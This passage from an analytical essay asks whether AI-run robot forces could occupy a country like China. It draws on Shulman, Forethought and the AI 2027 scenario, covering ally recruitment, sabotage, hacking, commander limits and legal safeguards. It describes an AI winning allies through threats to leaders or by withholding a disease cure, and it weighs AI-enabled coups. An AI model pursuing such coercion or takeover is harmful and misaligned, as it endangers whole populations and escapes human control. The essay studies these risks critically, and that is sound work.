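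Shulman says a conqueror could get local people to do much of the early work. The Spaniards did this when they recruited local allies against the Aztecs, and they later subjugated those allies too. An AI could offer a weaker faction technology and protection, threaten individual leaders, or release a disease and give the cure only to those who surrendered. It would need fewer allies than the Spaniards did, because it could make each one much stronger. Shulman is less confident about propaganda, and told Patel that people resist persuasion quite well.

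Recruiting local allies is a plausible way to divide a country, but it leaves the winner dependent on people, which machines were supposed to prevent. Those allies can bargain, lie and change sides until the winner has enough robots to do without them. They would also have reason to expect the fate of the Aztecs' enemies after that. A winner could avoid some of these steps by getting the loser's own AI to change sides, as the United States does in AI 2027, but only if the loser already depended on that AI.

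### Sabotage and rival AI

Robots need charging points, spare parts and communications, and people who would never attack a soldier might be willing to cut a cable. The winner would also have to keep replacing machines. If each robot lasted five years, a force of 28 million would need about 470,000 replacements a month, nearly half of the output that AI 2027 projects. If sabotage and hard use cut the average life to one year, it would need 2.3 million a month, and factories making a million a month could maintain a force of at most 12 million. Faster production would make up the losses, but an occupier losing machines at that rate would probably also be losing control of the streets.

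Hackers might do more damage than saboteurs. If millions of robots ran similar software, one flaw could let an enemy disable or capture a large share of them. Forethought considers this a serious route to a coup, but mainly for someone whose hacking tools are much better than everyone else's. A defeated country would usually have worse tools than the winner, so Chinese resisters with last year's AI might find few flaws they could exploit. A third country with AI nearly as good as the winner's would be more dangerous, as would an official in the winner's government with access to its best systems.

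### What the machines would still not settle

Larger forces don't guarantee success. Kneece and colleagues found three campaigns with more than 50 troops per 1,000 people that ended in defeat, and concluded that strategy and politics matter at least as much as numbers. Governments lost some of those wars because their own voters or allies stopped supporting them. Shulman could reply that people's approval doesn't matter once rebellion is impossible. That may be true inside the conquered country, but the winner would still have to deal with neighbours that feared being conquered next.

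The winner might also have to maintain the occupation indefinitely, since people who obeyed only because machines were watching might stop obeying if the winner withdrew the machines.

AI would not remove the ethical and legal limits that Shulman thinks held the Americans back in Vietnam and Afghanistan. It might weaken them in practice, since voters may care less about a war in which none of their soldiers die and no draftee comes home to describe what he did. But some proposed safeguards would make the machines less useful to a harsh occupier. Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids collective punishment, so an AI that followed it could not threaten to punish a whole city for one hidden laboratory. A winner that wanted to make such threats would have to build machines that ignored these rules, and it could then use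 those machines at home.

A force large enough to police China would be more than 20 times as large as today's active American armed forces. Forethought recommends that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. If 3,000 robots near the capital were enough for a coup, applying that limit to the whole force would require more than 9,000 separate commanders. Most of the robots would be an ocean away, so a looser limit might be safe for them. Their commanders could still refuse orders, as human officers always could, so the occupation would again depend on the consent of the people running it. The winner could avoid that by giving command to a small group, such as the committee of at most 20 people in AI 2027, but its own citizens would then have no more protection from the robots than the conquered population.
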